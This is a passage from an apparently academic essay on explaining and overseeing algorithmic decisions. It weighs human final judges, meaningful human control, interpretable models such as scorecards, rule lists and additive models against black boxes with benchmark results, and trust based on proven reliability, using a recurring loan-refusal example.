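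Public bodies also owe the wider community an account of their systems, whether or not any individual complains. Both duties can yield to privacy, security or a serious risk of gaming, but then the institution should give the hidden details to someone who can check them on the public's behalf. In Washington, these duties would have required the city to tell the dismissed teachers what the model in IMPACT measured and which of their records it used, defend the measure as a ground for dismissal, and provide someone who could answer Bax's question. The city would not have had to publish every calculation.

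## The view that a human must make the final judgment

An official who can explain a decision may have no power to change it. Suppose a bank employee reads our applicant the reasons for her refusal, but nothing she replies can change the outcome. People who find this unsatisfactory often want a final judge, meaning a human with the authority to accept, change or reject a machine's evaluation before it takes effect. On their view, the bank has not refused anyone until the loan officer agrees with the scorecard's 35.

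European data protection law contains a version of this idea, but *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) finds that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. The vagueness is understandable, since people want a human to make the final judgment for several reasons, and some of these require much more of that person than others.

### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, gave an early statement of the view in a 1976 book. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary with the same title as the book, he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a kind of computation that people can eventually program, while choosing comes from judgment, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. Weizenbaum thought that AI might well be possible, but that we should never let computers make important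 decisions because they would always lack compassion and wisdom. *The Limits of Computation*, which rereads him in light of ChatGPT, connects this to his belief that human thought cannot be reduced to logical functions.

In the loan example, subtracting 15 points for a missed payment and comparing the total with 40 is deciding. Somebody at the bank had to choose to treat missed payments as a reason for refusal, and somebody would have to choose whether a serious illness excuses a missed payment.

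Weizenbaum's argument doesn't depend on computers making mistakes, since a perfectly accurate scorecard would still only decide. But this also makes the argument easy to resist, because a sceptic can say that we value wise and compassionate judges for the decisions they make, so a program that made the same decisions would do just as well. A reply to the sceptic has to explain what a person contributes besides the decisions.

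### Four arguments for a final judge

One argument is that judging someone involves listening to her, so anyone who does it should be able to give reasons for the judgment and to change it on hearing a better reason. A learned model can do neither, the argument goes, so the judge must be human. The first premise has support in legal philosophy. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) quotes Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that defendants must have the chance to be heard "even if this is not necessary to reach the right result". The second premise is clearly true of the scorecard and the lender's network, which have no input for an argument. It is less clearly true of a language model, which could process our applicant's letter of complaint and produce a new recommendation with a paragraph of reasons. A defender of the argument has to say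 that producing a reason differs from being persuaded by it, and that the paragraph may not describe what changed the output.

A different argument concerns unusual cases. A rule fitted to past cases can use only the facts recorded about them. A new case may be different because of a fact that nobody recorded, and ignoring that fact would be unjust, so a person who can notice such facts should look at the case. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the underlying ideal individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this ideal.

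*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes how a targeting system could correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss that he is bathing or enjoying the sunshine, which might make a human hesitate to kill him. Wood and Rebera think nobody can codify the ability to notice what matters in a situation, because if people could, they would probably have programmed it already. This inference seems hasty, since learned models often pick up patterns that nobody could have written down. The argument is better if it relies on facts the system doesn't have. Suppose our applicant missed her payment because a payroll failure delayed her wages by a week, and this isn't among the 60 facts the network takes about her. The bank could add late wages as a 61st, but the next applicant may have missed a payment for another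 reason the bank didn't anticipate, such as being in a coma.

Human judgment can also create injustice, Binns warns, if people apply it unevenly. If the loan officer looks closely only at the files of applicants who write good letters, those applicants receive individual justice while the rest are judged by the score alone.

The argument from authority starts from the premise, which Lazar defends, that power over people is legitimate only if someone has authorised its holder. Constitutions and statutes give judges and welfare officials their powers, and a tool cannot hold an office. An official who accepts every output therefore lets the tool's developers exercise a power that nobody gave them. This is a good objection to handing over authority quietly, but a legislature could do it openly by passing a statute that gives a program's outputs legal force. Lucy (2023) describes jurists who think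 judges need not be human and would welcome something similar. The argument also has little force against the bank, whose owners may delegate their lending decisions much as they like.

Finally, somebody has to answer for a serious decision, which means explaining it, accepting blame if it was wrong and putting it right. A machine can't do these things, and it is unfair to blame a person for something she had no power to change. So a person with the power to change the decision must stand behind it. Wood and Rebera put the point in terms of roles. An AI system can take over the tasks that belong to a role, but the responsibility can only move to other people. (Philosophers disagree about whether it sometimes disappears.)

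However, a person can answer for a decision without having looked at it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random and is still responsible for the result. The executive who chose the lender's network could answer for all its refusals without having read any of the files. A manager who supervises the system as a whole seems able to have both authority and answerability. Only the need to listen and to notice unusual facts requires somebody to open our applicant's file.

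### Meaningful human control

It is easy to require a human somewhere in the process, but that person may have no real influence on it. Critics of autonomous weapons therefore began to ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. The campaigners did not define it exactly, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They agree with the critics that someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on does not control what follows.

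The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, recognise that she ought to go out, and find it almost impossible. Her behaviour doesn't respond to her reasons, so we excuse her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this theory by treating machines as parts of the process by which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for control.

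The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If the facts had been different in a way that mattered, the system should have behaved differently. For example, an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies gave good results, but it did so by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The lender's network might similarly mark people down for living in a postcode where many past borrowers defaulted. If it marked down a reliable borrower who lived there, it would fail to track the bank's reason for refusing loans.

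The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be in control at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

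The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will take care, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody controls the weapon, even though the programmers have the necessary knowledge and the commanders accept responsibility. A bank could easily end up in the same position. Its data scientists may know that the network does badly with self-employed people, while the loan officer who signs the letters thinks it works equally well for everyone.

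This account doesn't require anyone to approve each output, and the reasons a system tracks can be those of its designers or of legislators. A city can improve control over self-driving cars by giving them separate lanes, so that they don't meet cyclists they cannot handle. Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it, which is why she is culpable. The account therefore provides a test of whether a final judge is really in control, but it doesn't show that every decision needs one. People can also disagree about whether a system passes this test, because they disagree about whose reasons are relevant. The bank's shareholders may care only about repayment, while its customers also care about fair treatment.

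### What a final judge needs

A loan officer who is supposed to respond to reasons needs to know what the score is based on. She also needs to be competent in lending and know how the system tends to fail, so that she can notice what is unusual about a case. She needs time to apply this knowledge, and the authority to reject the score if she concludes that it is wrong.

Any of these can be missing while the others are present. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the usual difficulties of human operators as limited knowledge, too little time, and biases caused by how information is presented. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that involving a person guarantees little when a system works much faster and at a much larger scale than she can. Bank decisions are slower than weapons decisions, but an officer who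 must clear 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, too little to telephone an employer about late wages.

Authority depends partly on how the software works. In Liu and Xu's example, a doctor who disputes an AI diagnosis must be able to change it in the system, and the change must take effect. Authority also depends on management. If the bank makes the officer write a page of justification whenever she overrules the score, and nothing when she accepts it, she has formal authority but a strong incentive not to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible.

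The scorecard shows most clearly why information matters. Suppose two equally competent loan officers have the same time and authority, but one sees only "refuse, 35" while the other sees the whole calculation and the cut-off of 40. Our applicant tells both about the payroll failure and shows them a letter from her employer.

The first officer may well believe the applicant, but can't tell whether the missed payment lowered the score or the score is low for some other reason that makes the letter irrelevant. The officer can accept the 35, or ignore it and assess the application from scratch, but has no way to correct it. The second officer can see that the card took off 15 points because people who miss payments tend to repay less often, and that the letter undermines this reason in the applicant's case. Without the deduction the applicant has 50 points, so the officer approves the loan and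 can write down why. If the letter had been about something that lowered her score by only 3 points, the officer could have explained why the refusal stood.

With the neural network, even a list of the relevant facts may not be enough. Our applicant's estimate is 0.74 and the cut-off is 0.80. Suppose the officer learns that the missed payment lowered her estimate, but not by how much. If the drop was 0.10, setting the missed payment aside gives 0.84 and the officer should approve the loan. If it was only 0.01, the result is 0.75, still below the cut-off. The officer could ask for the network to be run again without the missed payment, which would answer this one question if the officer knew to ask it and had the time.

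### Giving people something better to do than check

A reviewer who spends the day checking outputs will often lack some of what she needs, so Buijsman concludes that institutions should usually give people a different job. He argues against philosophers who think an opaque system is acceptable if it is accurate enough. He first accepts their assumption that outcomes are what matter, then argues that it still favours explanations.

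Buijsman mainly argues that accurate outputs do not automatically produce accurate decisions, because a person usually decides how to use them. The outcome is good only if that person follows the system when it is right and corrects it when it is wrong. In the experiments he reviews, people often ignore good advice, or stop paying attention and accept bad advice. He thinks good explanations would help with both problems by showing whether an output rests on relevant features and by making it easier to check. Existing explanation methods have mostly failed to help, which he attributes to their failure to make the systems understandable. If he is right, this part of his case depends largely on explanations nobody can yet provide.

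Explanations also help people correct mistakes after a decision, especially when they dispute how a system weighed the facts rather than the facts themselves. Henin and Le Métayer propose letting people suggest an alternative decision boundary (the line between the cases a system accepts and those it rejects) and test it against the current one. Buijsman replies that nobody is sure where an opaque system's current boundary lies, so it is hard to say what the alternative changes or why it is better.

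Developers have a similar problem. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess, but many errors are subtler. Buijsman admits that expecting explanations to lead to precise repairs may be partly wishful, since developers can do little to a network besides retrain it. He sees some promise in research that isolates the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviour.

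Buijsman's procedural arguments do not depend on outcomes. He draws on Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy and Lazar's from legitimacy. He also draws on Vaassen, who holds that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals, and Chan, who says that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis to respect a patient's dignity and autonomy. Buijsman accepts that publishing a system's aims, biases and performance lets people protest against the system as a whole, though it doesn't help much with a mistake in one person's case.

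One might expect him to conclude that opaque systems have no place in serious decisions. He rejects this, because it would rule them out even where they could help. In his view it is the decision that people must be able to explain, and they can often do so without explaining the system that assisted them. What institutions should avoid is a system whose output has much the same content as the final decision, so that the human can only agree or disagree with it. He gives three examples of better arrangements:

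- In a system for suspected sepsis, the AI proposes hypotheses and further tests, and clinicians make the diagnosis from test results they understand.
- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each patient independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the patient went for further tests.
- At a health insurer, an AI system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee examines all the others without AI assistance, so a person can explain every rejection.

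The bank could copy the insurer. The network would approve everyone at or above 0.80, and a loan officer who never saw the scores would decide the remaining applications from the files. Our applicant would deal with a person who could listen to her and give reasons, and the bank would still save time on the easy cases.

These arrangements reduce the machine's influence without removing it. A clinician may never think of a test that the system failed to suggest, and Buijsman's argument depends on clinicians keeping the skill to think of such tests. The loan officer knows that every file on her desk belongs to someone the network did not approve, which is a hint to refuse. The bank could weaken the hint by mixing in some applicants with high scores. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite these problems, his outcome-based argument gives no reason to replace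 it with a less accurate process that people can explain. Only the procedural arguments would then count against the opaque system.

### Judgment and intuition with opaque systems

Wood and Rebera argue that when people have to work directly with an opaque system, good judgment can make up for part of what they don't understand about it. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for when no rule settles it. An experienced operator can apply this ability to the machine itself. They compare such an operator to an animal handler, who cannot inspect the animal's mind but learns from small cues what it is likely to do and when it is near its limits.

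They also treat judgment as a finite resource, which tiredness, stress and too many decisions use up. This leads to a rule about when to delegate. By default, a commander should not use an opaque system. If she expects an attack to require more decisions than she can make well, she should first look for subordinates or more predictable systems that can make some of them. If that isn't enough, she may delegate a limited task to the opaque system, such as intercepting incoming missiles. The less she understands the system, the more she should limit its use, and if she understands it too little, she should not use it at all. Superiors should take the choice away from anyone who lacks the judgment to make it.

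To prevent people from losing their skills, Wood and Rebera add that anyone who has delegated should end the day with almost no capacity for judgment left, since otherwise she delegated unnecessarily. This is hard to reconcile with their own warning that people become confused and overlook information as that capacity runs out. A commander who has used up hers is poorly equipped to handle a surprise, or to notice that she has reached her limit.

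The comparison with animal handling works only where people get regular feedback from a system that stays roughly the same. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain systems within weeks or months, after which an operator's sense of the old version may mislead her. Reliable intuitions are particularly hard to acquire in lending, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether the people she refused would have done so. She can become very confident without her judgment improving. Wood and Rebera regard judgment as a complement to technical and institutional safeguards, and in a bank it would need a lot of support from those safeguards.

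### Overruling a more accurate machine

The main objection to a human final judge is that she may make things worse for the people she judges. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) notes that AI systems sometimes seem to outperform humans by finding complex patterns that no human could feasibly detect. Suppose a bank's neural network is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 loan applicants. A loan officer overrules it 60 times, correcting 20 mistakes and adding 40, so the bank now makes 120. Some of the people harmed are reliable borrowers who do not get a loan, and others take on debts they cannot repay. It is little comfort to them that a human made the mistake. In medicine, a wrong override could mean a missed disease.

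The best reply is that a final judge doesn't have to be more accurate than the machine overall. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, she only has to be right more than half the time when she overrules it. Suppose the officer now intervenes only when she has found an error in the data or a relevant fact the network didn't have, such as the payroll failure. If she overrules it 20 times and is right in 15 of those cases, the bank's mistakes fall from 100 to 90. She might still do much worse than the network if she had to assess all 1,000 applicants alone.

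This reply supports giving the officer less power than many advocates of human judgment want. She should have to say what the network missed, and a bad feeling about an applicant would not be enough. She also needs to know which 60 facts the network uses, because otherwise she cannot tell whether the score already reflects the fact she has in mind. Experiments are needed to find out whether real reviewers can be this selective.

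The reply also works better for some decisions than for others. People who apply for loans or face dismissal often know things about their own lives that no record contains, so a reviewer who listens to them may well improve on the score. A patient usually can't tell the radiologist anything that changes what is in the image. If a system reads images more accurately than radiologists, and their corrections make its results worse on balance, the value of human judgment does not seem a good enough reason to let radiologists overrule the system.

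## The view that only readable models should decide about people

A loan officer can correct a scorecard that she can read, but she has no comparable way to correct the lender's neural network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should make serious decisions with interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. On her view, the lender should stop using the network. The usual alternative is to keep the black box and explain its outputs afterwards with a separate method, but these explanations may not match what the model did.

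Her position covers only high-stakes decisions, such as bail, where a mistake can do great harm. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), the field developed around tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing online advertisements, where an occasional mistake does little harm.

Rudin also has practical complaints about complicated models, which she illustrates with COMPAS. Its estimate of an offender's risk does not depend on how serious the current charge is, so judges have to account for the charge separately, and she suspects that many don't know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one mistake. With a model that used only three pieces of information, the figure would be about 3 percent.

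### Three kinds of readable model

A points scorecard adds up a few numbers, as our applicant's did. Experts have long written such cards by hand, but a program can also choose the points from data. RiskSLIM, which Rudin helped to develop, looks for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that fit past cases well, with a penalty for every item on the card. One of its cards uses five items to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. For example, it adds a point for people aged 18 to 24 and subtracts one for people aged 40 or over. A total of −1 means an estimated risk of 11.9 percent, and a total of 4 means 95.3 percent. A reviewer can redo the sum, check each fact against the file and ask whether an item deserves its points.

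A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that matches decides the case. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from criminal records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
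4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The second rule applies to a 22-year-old with two prior offences. If one of those offences was someone else's, no rule matches him and the prediction changes. A reviewer can work this out without a computer. She can also see that the rules leave out the seriousness of the charge, and that a 19-year-old man with a clean record gets the same prediction as one with ten convictions.

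CORELS chooses the list that minimises the share of past cases it gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01 and there are 1,000 past cases, a fourth if-then rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 10 mistakes. CORELS can rule out most of the enormous number of possible lists without trying them, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

An additive model replaces the scorecard's fixed points with curves. Each fact about the applicant has its own curve, and the model adds up one value from each. Scorecards are a special case of this, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains. A lender's additive model might look like this:

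score = 0.5 + f(income) + g(missed payments) + h(years at address)

probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose the curves give our applicant +0.6 for her income, −0.7 for the missed payment and +0.4 for her years at the address. Her score is 0.8, which makes her probability of repayment 0.69, below the cut-off of 0.80. If the missed payment had been recorded by mistake and the correct value were 0, her score would be 1.5 and her probability 0.82, so the bank would approve her.

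The curves can represent patterns that the scorecard can't. A first missed payment might lower the score a lot and a second one only a little more, or years at an address might stop counting after ten. A reviewer can also look for shapes that make no sense. If the income curve drops sharply at exactly $50,000, staff may have entered that figure whenever they didn't know the real one.

A plain additive model cannot represent how the effect of one fact depends on another. For example, a large overdraft might be a bad sign only for people with irregular wages. Developers can add joint terms for a few such pairs, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes this as a substantial improvement in accuracy. But a reviewer has to read each joint term as a surface instead of a curve, so the model soon stops being readable as more are added.

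### Why a readable model may be just as accurate

Readable models would be a poor choice for a bank if they made many more mistakes than black boxes, and many people assume they do. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, for instance, says machine learning often involves a trade-off between performance and explainability. Rudin calls it a myth that there has to be one. She thinks there is often no significant difference in performance when each column of the data already means something, such as income or number of prior offences.

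Her explanation is that a limited set of past cases rarely singles out one best model. Suppose a model predicts 85 percent of loans correctly in the long run, and the bank tests it on 1,000 of them. By chance alone, it will usually score anywhere from 83 to 87 percent, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from a slightly better or worse one. Income, savings and rent also carry much of the same information, so a model that relies mainly on one can do about as well as a model that relies on another. And some of what determines repayment, such as whether the borrower loses her job next year, is not in the data available to any model.

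Rudin calls the models that come close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of one event. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes some models that a simpler formula can approximate well, and therefore a readable one. She thinks such sets are often large, because very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data. But the argument is only about what is likely, since a large set could consist entirely of complicated models. Even if a readable model exists, it may be hard to find.

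Two models that are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 loan applicants may disagree about as many as 200, because they may be wrong about different people. Rudin welcomes having many equally accurate models because experts can pick the one they find easiest to read. But their choice also determines who gets a loan, and a refused applicant may reasonably object that an equally accurate model would have approved her.

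Readability can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from messy records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. Accuracy improved more when the team read the results, found problems in the data and tried again.

### What the comparisons found

Older comparisons mostly supported Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieved more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The remaining gap still matters if it leads a bank to wrongly refuse applicants.

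Rudin reports that, in predicting recidivism in Broward County, the rule list above and COMPAS had similar rates of each kind of correct and incorrect prediction. This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS but weak evidence about complex learned models, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and Rudin believes people could read it if its owner published it. The other studies she cites are more relevant because they compared standard and interpretable machine learning methods, which predicted recidivism about equally well.

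There is a similar result for credit. In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues won a prize with an additive model instead, and she reports that interpretable models did as well as the black boxes on FICO's data. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a new generation of additive models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes that work as strong evidence against a trade-off between performance and interpretability.

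*It's Just Not That Simple*, a 2022 paper by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, showed that whether a black box is more accurate than a readable model can depend on how one measures accuracy. The researchers trained models to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese school records belonged to students who would fail, and which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. In both cases, the best black box was right 89 percent of the time and the best readable model 88 percent. They assumed that the tax office could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so the relevant measure was how often a model was right about the houses it ranked highest. On that measure, the best black box scored 85 percent and the best readable model 78 percent for the houses, while both scored 77 percent for the students.

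By 2026 the readable models had stronger competition. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared many methods on four collections of classification datasets. Four of those methods show the range:

- Logistic regression gives each fact one fixed weight, much like a scorecard.
- The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees.
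- CatBoost is a black box that combines many decision trees, each of which reduces the errors of the earlier ones.
- TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network that its developers trained in advance to make predictions from tables. It takes the past cases as part of its input and needs no further training.

| Collection (number of datasets) | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
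|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The EBM scored nearly the same as CatBoost on two collections and at most 2 points lower on the others, which fits Rudin's claim fairly well. But it trailed TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. For a bank, that could mean 14 to 51 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants. The EBM did worse still at predicting quantities, such as prices. On 119 datasets, its average error was 0.60 of the spread in the true values, against 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.48 for TabICLv2.

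These averages may not apply directly to a bank. Eisenberg and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they trained every model on at most 1,600 past cases. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) report in *TabArena* that foundation models do especially well on small datasets, but a large lender has far more than 1,600 loans. They also examined 1,053 datasets from earlier comparisons, and only 51 met their standards for a realistic prediction task. Only 39 of the 300 datasets in TALENT, where the EBM did worst, met those standards. On TabArena-Lite, which draws on their selection, the EBM was 1.5 points behind TabICLv2.

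The choice of readable model matters, so a bank that has tried only one older type has not shown that it needs a black box. Billa and colleagues tested only interpretable methods, on 216 datasets. The EBM had a slight advantage in classification tasks, but the best method varied so much across datasets that they couldn't predict it from a dataset's characteristics. In *XNNTab* (2025), the better of two older readable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, trailed a black box called XGBoost by 1.5 to 4.2 points out of 100 on five datasets, and by about 10 and 19 points on two others.

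Some researchers now try to make foundation models partly readable. Eisenberg and colleagues propose using TabICLv2 to find past cases similar to the applicant's, then fitting a simple weighted sum for her alone. Their method came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that bases each prediction on past cases with visible weights. On 55 datasets, its most accurate version scored 82.9 percent, against 83.3 for the foundation model it adapts.

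With the first method, our applicant could check how each fact contributed to her score. But she couldn't see why the network selected those past cases, and a fact with a weight of zero might still have influenced the selection. Her neighbour would also get a different formula. Unlike a printed scorecard, these methods don't give everyone the same rule to argue about.

### Whether people understand readable models

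Bell and colleagues also tested whether people found the supposedly interpretable models easier to understand. They recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. Each participant saw one black box and one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula. Some of the black boxes came with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. Participants had to predict a model's output for one student or house, and to name the feature that most influenced the model's outputs overall.

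On average, participants did about equally well with both kinds of model, and they rated the readable ones more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree often assumed that the feature at the top of the diagram was the most important, despite instructions to the contrary. Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra information overwhelmed some participants.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks a model is understandable just because it is a tree or a formula, but less so for Rudin's main argument, because the tasks did not involve finding a false record or adjusting a score for a fact the model didn't have. Participants could often guess an output from common sense and the list of important features that everyone received, and they spent only about ten minutes on the whole survey. A loan officer who uses the same card every day should get better at reading it. Still, a bank that chooses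 a readable model to help its reviewers should check that they can read it.

### Where readable models run out

A model's readability depends on its size as well as its form. Rudin says people can handle only about seven things at once, and a scorecard with 400 items is no easier to understand than many black boxes. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six levels for this reason, but even a six-level tree can have 64 endpoints.

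Rudin answers that a large model can still give short explanations. A bank might have hundreds of separate grounds for refusing an applicant, one of which is a recent late payment combined with a high share of late accounts. If that ground applies to her, it is enough to justify the refusal under the bank's rules, and she doesn't need to read the others. This works for the applicant but not for an auditor, who has to judge all the grounds.

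Readable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin points to neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. People can see which parts the network matched, and those matches determine its answer. But most of the network is an ordinary neural network, so people cannot read how it measures similarity.

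No readable model comes close to general-purpose language models at understanding free text or answering open questions. A defender of readable models can reply that a bank doesn't need these abilities for the decision itself. A language model could read our applicant's letter and record that her wages arrived late, and a scorecard could then take this into account. The first step would be opaque, but a person could check it by reading the letter. Dividing the work this way is harder when the task has no short list of relevant facts, as in judging an essay. When no readable model is good enough, developers can still disclose a lot about a black box, as Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*.

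A readable model can also be unjust. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess designed a scorecard for predicting parole violations that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". The CORELS list predicts that every man aged 18 to 20 in its database will be arrested again, which is harsh because he can't change his age or sex. Rudin claims only that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model. That seems right, since anyone who reads the CORELS rule about young men can object to it, but someone still needs the power to remove it.

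### What would settle the question for one use

Rudin considers two possible laws. The first would forbid black boxes for certain serious decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The second would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Rudin acknowledges that the first law could discourage companies from developing useful systems. Someone would also have to decide what counts as equally accurate. The second law would at least produce evidence about interpretable models that is often missing now. Companies have little reason to volunteer this evidence, because it is hard to charge for each use of a simple model, such as a list of three rules, that anyone can copy.

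To compare the two kinds of model fairly, our lender would have to make a serious attempt at building both on the same data. It should test them on later loans, at the cut-off it will use, and count wrongful refusals separately from bad debts. It would also have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the models would refuse, since otherwise it would never learn which refusals were mistakes.

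The test should include the loan officers. Suppose the additive model makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 applicants and the network makes 90. If officers who can read the curves remove 15 mistakes on balance, while officers who see only the network's output remove 2, the bank ends up with 85 mistakes using the additive model and 88 using the network. The readable model would then be the better choice even on accuracy alone. If the network still made clearly fewer mistakes after review, supporters of readable models would have to argue that being able to read the grounds of a decision is worth the additional wrongful refusals and bad debts.

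## The view that proven reliability is enough

Suppose the lender's network still makes fewer mistakes than the readable model after loan officers review the outputs of both. Many people would then tell the lender to use the network. They think a system deserves trust if careful tests show it works better than the alternatives, whether or not anyone can follow its calculations.

### The argument from medicine

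Supporters of this view often compare black boxes to drugs. Doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although nobody is sure why it works. Evidence that patients get better justifies these prescriptions. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, so a large difference in results probably comes from the treatment, even if the trial doesn't show how the treatment works. If such evidence is enough to justify prescribing a drug, it seems it should also be enough to justify using a program that looks for cancer in scans.

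An explanation can also be convincing and wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and the muscle beneath it, because they thought taking out more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. The reasoning was easy to understand, but clinical trials eventually undermined it. By then many women had undergone a more drastic operation than they needed.

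The philosopher Alex John London, a leading defender of judging medical AI by its results, complains in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that medical professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better. But many statistical methods are simple enough for a person to read, so their success against unaided judgment does not show that black boxes are better than scorecards.

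If a black box is more accurate, refusing to use it can do serious harm. Suppose it detects 950 of every 1,000 cases of a disease and the best interpretable model detects 900. A hospital that chooses the interpretable model misses 50 more patients in every 1,000. Critics have called the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reject this charge in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*. They argue that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this gives designers a reason to provide them. The black box would not help the 50 patients if doctors ignored it. Buijsman similarly replies that accurate outputs don't guarantee accurate decisions. But both replies depend on how people respond to black boxes, which training might change.

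The argument from medicine does not support trusting every system with a high score. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and a hospital should likewise use a system only for tasks on which it has been tested. The tests should use data from several places, compare the system with current practice, and continue after the hospital starts using it. Few lenders or employers do anything comparable to a drug trial. Developers more often compare a model's outputs with old records, which shows how well it predicts those records but not how acting on its predictions affects people.

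Medicine also differs from lending because a patient and her doctor both want her to recover, and she can usually refuse the treatment. Our applicant and the bank may want different things, and she cannot opt out of the bank's decision if it refuses her. If Vredenburgh is right that people need reasons in order to defend their interests, our applicant is owed more than a good trial result.

### Trusting the process that produced the result

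In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing an opaque system's results if a reliable process produced them. A reliable process is one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

Their example is a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Suppose it recommended the right dose for the last 100 patients. If it did so because it is reliable, its next recommendation is more likely to be right than if it had merely been lucky. Doctors therefore need evidence of reliability, and Durán and Jongsma take four kinds from earlier work by Durán and Formanek:

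- Verification and validation compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis examines whether a result reflects the core of the model or comes from a poor simplification.
- The history of implementations includes failures as well as successes.
- Expert knowledge allows specialists to judge whether the results make sense.

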